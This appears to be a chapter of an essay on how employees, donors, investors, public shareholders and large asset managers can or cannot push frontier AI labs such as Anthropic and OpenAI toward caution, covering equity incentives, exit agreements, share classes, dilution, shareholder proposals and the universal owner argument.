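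### Staff who may put safety first

The argument assumes that shareholders will want what is good for the share price. Many people joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and some could have earned as much elsewhere. The chapter's biggest weakness is probably that it treats employees mainly as people with money at stake, even though it discusses founders' mixed motives at some length.

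A lab's staff can change quickly. The early employees of a small safety-minded company accepted the risk that their shares would be worth nothing. Someone who joins when the company is worth $1 trillion has less need to believe in its mission, and later recruits soon outnumber the early ones. The early employees also have the most valuable holdings, because they received their shares when the price was low. So the people with the strongest record of concern about safety may have the most to lose from a delay.

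Some employees have promised to give shares away, but they may still care about the share price. Anthropic offered to match early employees' donations, reportedly giving charities three shares for each one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity. Suppose someone with $1 million of shares pledges half. With the match, charities can expect $2 million. If the price falls by 10%, the employee loses $50,000 and the charities lose $200,000. Without the pledge, the only loss would be the employee's $100,000.

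Employees who have pledged shares to charities they care about may worry more about the share price than they did before. If the charities work on AI safety, a donor might accept the loss from delaying a release, since a dangerous release could undo what the money was meant to achieve. But donors can also easily persuade themselves that their donations will do more good than the delay.

Selling shares reduces the pressure more reliably. Suppose two employees each hold $1 million of shares, but one has $100,000 in savings and the other has $9 million from earlier tender offers. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each of them $100,000, about 9% of the first employee's wealth and 1% of the second's. The second employee could also afford to resign.

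Regular tender offers may make staff more independent in the long run, although each one gives them a reason to avoid trouble until the sale is complete. The offers also make it easier for cautious employees to leave, and a lab that loses those employees may become less careful.

The chapter's conclusion could still be right. A few hundred employees who want to protect their shares could frighten a board by walking out, but so could a few hundred who want a model delayed. The argument shows that staff have the power to overrule a board and a financial reason to use that power to speed up releases, but not that they usually will.

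### OpenAI's exit agreements

Shares can also discourage employees from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity. It could also exclude them from tender offers, which would have made their equity almost impossible to sell.

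Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned that spring and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. A large financial stake doesn't silence everyone, but very few people would make his choice, and OpenAI's threat could keep the others quiet even if the company never carried it out.

After the report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI these powers. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, unless the promise was mutual. It later said former staff could take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

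Anthropic had also put promises not to criticise the company in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had never tied these promises to vested equity and would not enforce them.

Employees' fear of retaliation went beyond these contracts. In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI staff, accused AI companies in an open letter of retaliating against those who raised safety concerns. They asked the companies not to withhold vested equity from critics. The Verge covered the letter in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks.

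Unvested shares still give a lab some leverage over its employees. An engineer who resigns in protest two years into a four-year award normally loses half of it, even if the contract doesn't require silence.

### Resignations and "Pacing the Frontier"

Several people have publicly resigned from AI labs over safety or related concerns. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not name a decision he thought was unsafe. A month later Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal.

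None of these departures is known to have stopped a release. They gave outsiders information, and each lab lost someone who had been willing to object from the inside. Leike's move also shows that a resignation can strengthen a competitor the departing employee considers safer.

In July 2026 a much larger group of employees signed an open letter, which didn't require anyone to leave. The one-sentence letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the aim as a verifiable brake, one that would let companies and countries check that others had slowed down too.

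The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence.

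Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The letter was therefore hardly a protest against management. OpenAI also issued a statement supporting it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes the company as saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

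In the letter, more than a thousand people at frontier labs, many of whom presumably own shares, asked for a way to slow their industry, but they didn't ask their employers to slow down alone. If one lab pauses, its customers may go to competitors and its shares may fall. If all the labs slow down together, each can keep roughly its place in the market, so the shareholders of any one lab lose less. The letter is good evidence that many employees worry about the pace of development, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a fall in their own lab's share price to reduce the risk, so it counts less against the superstakeholder argument than it first appears to.

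### Anthropic's Class E shares

Anthropic's employees now have a vote that doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Under Anthropic's prospectus, employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and can be voted only on limited matters. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. Before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard, described a plan to give staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

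Employees vote on the trust's fourth board seat when the trust and the board's nominating committee disagree over appointing or removing a director, and their vote settles the disagreement, but they don't choose the candidate.

The employees' vote on removing a director could matter more than their vote on appointing one. Suppose a director appointed by the trust gradually comes to side with the founders. If the trust tried to replace that director, the committee objected, and the employees voted to keep the director, the founders' side would keep its majority on the board. If the employees instead blocked a new appointment, the seat would stay empty and the board could split evenly.

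Changing the trust's powers is a bigger step than winning one seat. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, according to Fortune (2026). The charter in force when loops read it gave shareholders no way to do this against the trust's wishes. The trust's special share could become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several other share classes agreed. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

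If Mowshowitz's point about the founders and employees overruling the trust also applies to changes in its powers, Class E is a second safeguard, because the founders could not make those changes without the staff's votes. The strength of this safeguard depends on the majority required. If the founders needed two-thirds of the Class E votes, just over a third could block a change, but if they needed only a simple majority, blocking it would take about half.

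Employees have some advantages in this role because they know more about the lab's models and safety practices than outside investors do, and their Class E shares don't let them profit from a higher share price. But most employees probably also own other shares that do, while the trustees have no financial stake. If the Harvard chapter is right about superstakeholders, Anthropic has given them a formal vote over the body that is supposed to resist commercial pressure. These voters aren't fully independent of the founders either, because two founders are Anthropic's chief executive and president, and its executives decide whom to hire and dismiss.

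## Donors and investors who put safety before returns

Some early backers of OpenAI and Anthropic funded them more out of worry about AI than hope of profit. At the time, a few million dollars could still pay for much of a lab's work.

A donor to a nonprofit receives no shares, and therefore no votes or claim on profits. A mission-minded investor buys shares but would accept a lower return in exchange for influence over how the lab behaves. Many ordinary investors also say they care about safety, which commits them to nothing. When Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, Dario Amodei said he was thrilled to have investors "that support us in this mission", according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). Those investors included both Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long feared AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, but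 a lab's thanks don't show which of its investors would tolerate a long delay.

What a backer asked for and gave up is better evidence of whether they put safety before returns. But Anthropic's early investors are poor examples of sacrifice, because their shares became some of the most profitable investments ever made.

| Backer | Contribution | Shares | Formal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, at OpenAI | $30 million grant, 2017 | None | Board seat |
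| Elon Musk, at OpenAI | At least $38 million in donations | None | Board seat until 2018, as a co-founder |
| Jaan Tallinn, at Anthropic | Led the $124 million round, 2021 | Yes | None |
| Dustin Moskovitz, at Anthropic | Part of the same round | Yes, until 2025 | Board observer |
| FTX, at Anthropic | $500 million, 2022 | Yes, without votes | None |

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, approached it about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership, in which it would give $10 million a year for three years and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's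 *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) stresses that the grant was not an investment, and that the case for it depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy.

The donor's seat on OpenAI's board was cheap for the voting power it carried. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed four remaining directors, including Karnofsky, so a donor that owned no shares had a quarter of the board's votes. Microsoft later invested billions and got no vote on the board.

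In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman argued that Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so the lab must have wanted the approval of a funder trusted by people who worried about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, OpenAI got most of what it wanted on the day of the announcement, and Karnofsky had little to bargain with afterwards. A threat to stop funding OpenAI would not have had much effect either, because Open Philanthropy had chosen not to be a dominant funder, partly so that OpenAI wouldn't depend on it.

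Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Open Philanthropy meant to review whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders still can't tell, because directors exert influence largely through private conversations. OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 while Karnofsky was on the board, though he may not have wanted to prevent either.

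His personal ties make the case harder to judge. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, an OpenAI researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy. He probably learned more about the lab through those ties than he would have from board papers, but they also made him less of an outsider.

He left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis launched Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it a few months later and was among the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Some of Open Philanthropy's influence may therefore have outlasted its grant, although the grant gave it no right to choose her. Any such influence ended after the dismissal, when the directors who cared about safety lost their seats, as the law professor Jesse Fried says in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell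 a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

### Musk's donations and the 2026 verdict

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He also had a board seat, but as a co-founder.

While Elon Musk was still donating to OpenAI, he could threaten to stop. By OpenAI's account, he withheld funding in 2017, during talks about creating a for-profit company in which he wanted a majority of the shares and the chief executive's job. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries in the meantime. The other founders refused Musk's terms, and he left the board. OpenAI said publicly that he left because Tesla's growing work on AI might create a conflict of interest.

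After that, Musk's only recourse was the courts, and he sued in August 2024. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by turning into a business, and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Musk had three years to bring the claims, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors found he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed with its finding and dismissed both claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

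The jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose or whether a donor could hold it to that purpose. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* also explains that the verdict was about timing. The verdict still matters to donors because a lab can change gradually over several years, and a donor who waits to see how the change turns out may lose the right to object.

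Musk was also an awkward representative of donors because, as OpenAI's lawyer told the jury, he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were not donors but had legal authority over the nonprofit, did obtain safety commitments from the restructuring.

Musk's $38 million in donations to OpenAI entitled him to no financial return. An investor who put in the same amount could at least have made money, up to $3.8 billion under the 100-fold cap for OpenAI's earliest investors.

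### Tallinn and Moskovitz at Anthropic

Tallinn had tried the same approach before Anthropic, as an early investor in DeepMind and a member of its board. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in 2023 in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. DeepMind's outside shareholders lost their say when Google bought the whole company in 2014.

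Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round with mixed feelings. He liked the idea of a lab focused on safety, but also saw it as "proliferation", since another competitor might make everyone move faster. Instead of taking a board seat, he argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to share his worries. This gave Tallinn an indirect voice on the board for about three years. Muehlhauser left in 2024, when Anthropic's trust, rather than its early investors, chose a new director, Jay Kreps.

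By 2023 he was saying that "Plan A failed". He was disappointed that Anthropic had declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He still considered it the most careful of the labs and said it had held back Claude to deal with safety concerns, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such systems.

Tallinn's doubts have since hardened. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in December 2026 that he expects human extinction within a few years if people do not keep AI under control. He wants training to stop but existing models to stay in use. He also welcomed the Trump administration's decision to keep one of Anthropic's strongest models from the public. He had led the company's first large funding round, yet he was looking to a government to restrain it, which suggests that his shares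 gave him little power to do so himself.

Moskovitz had slightly more access, as a board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from selling it. Their spokesman has declined to name the nonprofit. When Anthropic went public, Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down (quoted in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

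Neither man's objections stopped Anthropic from training new models. Both men are credible critics because they spoke out even though a slowdown could have reduced the value of shares they had bought, and journalists pay attention when a company's own backers call it dangerous. This gives them some influence, but any well-known critic has the same kind.

### FTX's stake and its sale

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, about four times the size of the previous year's entire round. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent donor to work on AI risk, so he seemed like the kind of investor a cautious lab might want. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that he saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give FTX non-voting shares.

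FTX collapsed that November. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, whose deposits had helped pay for investments like this one. The managers of the bankruptcy took control of the Anthropic shares, by then about 8% of the company. Their job was to raise as much money as possible for the people FTX owed, so they had no reason to prefer a buyer who worried about AI safety.

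They sold the shares in two batches in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was a company owned by the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, which bought roughly $500 million worth. Other buyers included the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Fidelity. Anthropic excluded Saudi investors from this sale but did not limit it to buyers who shared its aims. Abu Dhabi therefore owned part of Anthropic more than a year before Amodei told staff that he would seek money from the Gulf.

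FTX's lack of votes limited the damage. If it had held voting shares, its creditors' representatives could have voted them and then sold that voting power to the highest bidder. But the same terms would have denied FTX a formal say even if Bankman-Fried had been honest and wise. A lab that withholds votes to protect itself from unreliable investors also limits the formal influence of investors who would urge caution.

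Mission-minded shareholders can be replaced by ordinary buyers even if they don't go bankrupt. Tallinn's policy has roughly been to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and several of Anthropic's founders and employees have similar plans for their shares. They have to sell their shares to spend the money, and on a stock exchange the buyer could be anyone.

### Whether Anthropic needed safety-minded money

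People who defend investing in a cautious lab usually argue that the lab would exist anyway, that money from safety-minded investors replaces money from people who care less about safety, and that early backers keep some influence as the lab grows. The strength of this case depends largely on whether the lab needed those investors.

Tallinn thinks Anthropic did not need his money. He believes that prominent AI founders can raise money easily, and that venture funds would have backed the company from the start without him, perhaps at a higher price. Later fundraising by former OpenAI staff supports his view, since Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both raised very large sums from venture funds for companies with no product. But they did so after ChatGPT had made investors much more eager to fund such companies. Without Tallinn's money in 2021, Anthropic might have started later or smaller.

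Such backers provide more than money. Tallinn accepts that pointing to safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, though he isn't sure. If it did, $124 million from a venture fund would not have been a perfect substitute, and the investors bear more responsibility for the lab's existence than the argument implies. This is close to Hoffman's complaint about OpenAI. At least one person who feared AI turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

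The investment can still make sense even if the lab might have depended on it. Suppose an investor believes that an additional frontier lab would do ten times as much harm as the investor's influence would do good. Investing is then worthwhile if the chance that the lab needs the investor's money is below 10%. Tallinn would put the chance well below that. Someone who put it at 30% should have refused. Neither estimate can be checked, because no one can observe what would have happened in 2021 without the investment.

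The claim about displacing other money is weaker. A venture fund that loses its place in one round can still invest in a competitor, or in the same lab a year later. The 2021 round was also less than 0.1% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026. Almost all the rest came from people and companies with ordinary reasons to invest.

If Anthropic could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, Tallinn's investment did little harm, but Anthropic also had little reason to give him anything in return. An investor has the most bargaining power over a lab that would struggle without them, and funding such a lab is most likely to add a competitor. Tallinn's own explanation partly avoids this problem. He believes the founders didn't want venture funds' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, his main contribution was to leave them alone, and its value depended on their judgement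 rather than his.

### How dilution affects an early backer

When a company issues new shares, existing holders who buy none of them end up owning a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. If a funding round sells a fraction *d* of the company, their stake falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the money raised divided by the company's value after the round.

Suppose a safety-minded investor pays $100 million for 20% of a new lab, which then raises money four more times (the figures are invented).

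| Later round | Money raised | Company's value afterwards | Part sold | Early investor's stake | Cost of staying at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $2.5 billion | 20% | 16.0% | $100 million |
| 2 | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10% | 14.4% | $400 million |
| 3 | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% | 13.0% | $2 billion |
| 4 | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 5% | 12.3% | $10 billion |

The investor still holds more than three-fifths of the original stake, now worth about $123 billion. Dilution is therefore a poor objection on financial grounds. It also reduces voting power more slowly than critics tend to suggest, because a highly valued lab can raise very large sums by selling small stakes. In March 2025, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion by selling only about 5.7% of the company.

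But an early investor can rarely afford to keep the same share as the company raises more money. Staying at 20% in the example costs another $12.5 billion. A holder of 10% of Anthropic would have had to pay $4.65 billion to keep that share through the March 2025 round and the $13 billion and $30 billion rounds that followed. Even professional investors end up with small stakes. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, and no venture firm owns more than 5%, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

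New classes of shares can reduce an early investor's voting power more than dilution does. If the lab in the example gave its founders a share like Anthropic's Class F, the investor's 12.3% of the ordinary votes would immediately become about 6.1% of all votes, even if the lab raised no money.

A right written into the charter would hold up better than a percentage stake because new funding rounds would not automatically shrink it. An early backer could ask for a veto over changes to the lab's purpose, for example, or for a director whom later investors cannot remove. Later investors might still insist on ending such a right before they invest. The best time to ask for one is when the lab is small and has few other offers. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky but no published right to name his successor, and no public evidence shows that Tallinn, Moskovitz or FTX obtained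 a lasting veto at Anthropic.

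## Public shareholders and large asset managers

Early backers who sell their shares rarely control who ends up with them, and since November 2026 almost anyone can own part of Anthropic. Its public offering totaled 1.127 billion Class A shares, including the extra shares its underwriters had the option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 6% of the company.

Many people will own these shares without choosing them. An index fund buys every company in a stock market index, usually in proportion to its size. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects such funds to bring Anthropic into ordinary American retirement plans. Asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard run the largest index funds and cast most of the votes that come with the funds' shares.

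### What changes when a lab lists

A listed American company publishes its accounts every quarter, pays an outside auditor to check the annual ones, and reports certain major events within four business days. It also can't give important news to favoured shareholders first, unless they agree to keep it confidential. But the auditor doesn't check safety claims, and no securities rule specifically requires a lab to report a worrying test result.

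Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the informal effect of going public could matter as much as the rules. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, he told Ortutay (2026) that many more people will ask a listed lab questions, and that the lab will answer partly because it wants investors to trust it.

Listing also gives the company a share price that changes all day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed just over $97. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) notes that American indexes hit seven-month lows the same day. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 the next day, a further fall that took about $150 billion off the company's value. Movements of this size make it hard to tell what shareholders think of any one safety decision, although managers and staff will still notice when the price drops after such a decision.

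Analysts at banks and brokers forecast a listed company's revenue and profit, and its share price often falls when it misses those forecasts. The broker Needham began covering Anthropic on its first day of trading with a "buy" rating and a price target of $150, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). That target is 81% above the offer price, so at least one analyst already expects a lot of growth.

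Some evidence suggests that forecasts change what managers do. In a survey of about 400 American finance chiefs, published in 2005, roughly 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if that somewhat reduced the company's value. Safety research is the same kind of spending, because cutting it raises this quarter's profit and any harm comes later. However, the survey covered ordinary companies, and most of their chief executives had less protection from shareholders than Anthropic's founders have.

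It is unclear how much patience Anthropic will need from its shareholders. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking for patience while it spends billions of dollars more than it takes in. Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Both could be right, since its computing bills will grow.

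### What Class A holders can and can't decide

Class A holders vote on the three board seats that the trust does not fill, on mergers and most charter amendments, and on proposals from other shareholders. The founders' Class F share outweighs them on all of these unless the founders deadlock. The people who bought in the offering hold a 6% stake but cast roughly 5% of the general vote, because they share the Class A vote with the founders, employees and earlier investors.

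Class A shareholders have a few rights that the founders can't easily outvote. Delaware law normally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that would worsen that class's rights, so the founders probably couldn't strip Class A of its powers using the Class F share alone. Class A holders can also sue or sell their shares.

They have no power to decide whether Anthropic trains or releases a model, or to force it to accept a takeover. Gadinis uses Twitter to explain the point about takeovers. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that their duties to shareholders left them little choice but to sell. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest against such a price.

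Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may act against buyers' financial interests, so a shareholder who loses money when it delays a model will struggle to claim that the company hid the possibility. The warning doesn't help a shareholder who wants more caution, because it isn't a promise to be cautious.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. The lower price would compensate them in advance for some of the profit Anthropic might give up by being cautious, so they would have less reason to complain about that caution later.

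### Public shareholders at SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, a record until Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's public shareholders own part of xAI, but Musk has more votes than they do.

Texas law could also limit the options of SpaceX's public shareholders. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A year later, Texas began letting listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before suing directors on the company's behalf. At a company worth more than $1 trillion, 3% is over $30 billion of shares. Texas also lets listed companies based there accept proposals only from shareholders who own at least $1 million of stock or 3% of the votes. These limits apply only if a company adopts them.

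OpenAI had not gone public when Anthropic did, although Axios had expected it to publish a prospectus by then. OpenAI's investors still depend on private contracts for information, and the public can own it only indirectly, mainly through publicly traded shareholders such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

### What shareholder proposals on AI have asked for

A shareholder proposal is a request, usually for a report or a change of policy, that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. It doesn't bind the board even if it passes. To submit one, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three, under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, adopted in 2020. Nobody who first bought Anthropic shares in the offering could therefore submit a proposal before November 2027.

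Companies may leave shareholder proposals about their "ordinary business" off the ballot, and a request to delay a particular model would probably fall into that category. Activists therefore ask for reports instead. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on the risks of how the company obtains data to train AI. This was probably the highest vote for an AI proposal at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta in recent years.

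The group took similar proposals to Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2025. Other shareholders asked Alphabet to assess how its AI-targeted advertising affects human rights, and asked Meta to report on deepfakes in the sexual exploitation of children. At Microsoft's meeting that December, after reports about the Israeli military's use of its AI and cloud services, investors asked how well the company checks whether customers use those services to violate human rights. All of these proposals failed.

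The proposals concerned copyright, privacy, discrimination and abuse, where there are already victims and lawsuits. None addressed whether the company's most advanced models could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. A shareholder who votes for a report on training data may have no view on how fast a lab should develop its next model, so even a high vote is weak evidence that shareholders want to slow development.

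Getting proposals onto the ballot also became less predictable. For the October 2025 to September 2026 season, the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most disputes over whether a company could exclude a proposal. Companies could rely more on their own lawyers' opinions, and shareholders who disagreed had to consider going to court.

### How to read a vote at a founder-controlled company

A proposal can look unpopular at Meta even when most outside shareholders support it. If a fraction *y* of all votes cast are in favour, and a founder who opposes the proposal casts a fraction *z* of them, support among everybody else is

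*y* / (1 − *z*)

In May 2024, about 17% of the votes at Meta supported a proposal for a report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. If every shareholder had voted, and Mark Zuckerberg had cast his 61% of the votes against the proposal, support among the other shareholders would have been 17/39, or about 44%.

But some shareholders never vote. If shareholders other than Zuckerberg had cast only 80% of their votes, they would have cast 31.2 for every 61 of his, making *z* about 0.66 and support among them just over 50%. The same 17% could therefore mean that the proposal narrowly lost or narrowly won among outside shareholders, so anyone who quotes such a figure should state the assumed turnout. The estimate also counts other Meta insiders as outsiders, which makes outside support look lower than it was.

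Anthropic's results will need the same adjustment. The founders' Class F share and Class A shares together carry roughly 57% of the general vote, so a proposal they opposed would receive only about 43% even if every other vote supported it. If half of the other votes supported it, the published figure would be about 21%.

Microsoft and Amazon have no majority shareholder, so their published vote results need little correction for a controlling holder's votes. A proposal at Microsoft that received 36% of the vote failed, but most boards would want to find out which shareholders were unhappy after a vote that large.

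### The universal owner argument

Some people hope that the largest funds will push for caution because they own shares in nearly every large public company. The scholars James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed this idea around 2000, calling such funds "universal owners". When one company pollutes a river, its shareholders may profit, but a universal owner also holds shares in the fishing company and the water utility downstream. It can't escape the damage by selling one stock, so it should want the pollution to stop.

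Suppose a lab could release a model now or test it for another six months. Releasing it now would add $10 billion to the lab's value but lead to cyberattacks that cost other listed companies $30 billion. The early release might also raise productivity at those companies. The figures in the table are invented.

| Effect of releasing now | Total | Investor with 5% of the lab only | Fund with 5% of every listed company |
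|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the lab | +$10 billion | +$500 million | +$500 million |
| Damage to other companies | −$30 billion | None | −$1.5 billion |
| Result without productivity gains | −$20 billion | +$500 million | −$1 billion |
| Productivity gains at other companies | +$40 billion | None | +$2 billion |
| Result with productivity gains | +$20 billion | +$500 million | +$1 billion |

Without the productivity gains, the fund should want the tests and the investor who owns only the lab should not. With those gains, the fund benefits more than that investor from an immediate release. A fund that owns shares across the whole market has reason to care about side effects, but many investors expect AI's side effects to be very good for profits. Climate campaigners can use the universal owner argument more easily because few companies outside the energy industry benefit when an oil producer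 pumps more.

The fund's calculation also leaves out anyone whose loss doesn't reduce a company's profits, and it weighs a catastrophe differently from how most people would. Suppose that faster development would raise the value of a $1 trillion fund by 2% but carry a 1% chance of destroying everything. The fund's average value would still rise by almost 1%. A manager who looked only at the average should accept that gamble, even though the fund's clients, who would also be risking their lives, should not.

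A stronger version of the argument concerns racing between labs. Like Amazon and Google, an index fund has stakes in competing labs, so it loses less when one lab's delay sends customers to another. Axios expects most institutions to hold the big AI companies almost as if they were an index, so many institutions should care less about which lab is ahead. These institutions could support a slowdown across all the labs and lose much less than any single lab's shareholders would. The argument is weaker for private labs and for Chinese competitors that the fund doesn't own.

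### Why large funds might not act

Even when a fund's investors would benefit from caution at an AI lab, the fund's manager has little financial incentive to push for it. Some large index funds charge about 0.03% of assets a year. At that rate, if a manager's intervention at a lab added $1 billion to its clients' savings, the manager would earn an extra $300,000 a year, enough to employ only a few experts on frontier models. Competing funds that own the same shares would benefit without sharing the expense. Intervening might also annoy companies whose retirement plans the manager hopes to run.

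The voting records fit this explanation. In the year to June 2024, BlackRock supported about 4% of shareholder proposals on environmental and social matters, and Vanguard supported none in the United States. Both managers said that many of the proposals asked for too much or for things companies already did. That may be true, but a manager that took the universal owner argument seriously would probably have supported more proposals.

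Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, fits the theory better. It manages one national portfolio, so it doesn't compete for clients. In late 2025 it said it would vote for a proposal asking Microsoft to report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. It was also willing to vote against chief executive Satya Nadella as chair of the board. But its votes alone couldn't change the result.

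American managers also have legal reasons for restraint. A manager owes a duty to each fund separately, and those funds may have different interests. In the table's example without productivity gains, an index fund should support the tests, while a technology fund from the same manager might lose from them. Managers of company pension plans must act only to provide benefits to the members, so they can't accept lower returns simply because the public would be safer. They can argue that caution protects the whole portfolio, but they would need evidence, and nobody can measure how one lab's delay affects the whole stock market.

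Under SEC guidance issued in February 2025, a holder of more than 5% of a company's shares may also now have to file much more detailed reports about its holdings and plans if it pressures the company, for instance by threatening to vote against directors unless they change a policy. Large managers prefer to file a shorter form, and can usually continue to do so if they explain their views without making threats.

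A request to several labs at once makes the most sense for a universal owner, but it could also carry the most legal risk. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce output. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. A manager that asked Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic to slow down together would have to expect similar accusations.

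Large funds have little influence at Anthropic. The founders can outvote them, and an index fund can't threaten to sell because it has to hold what is in the index. It can still try to persuade the directors by meeting them or publishing its views. A fund has more influence at Microsoft or Amazon, where each share carries one vote, and could use that influence to ask how those companies treat the labs they supply.

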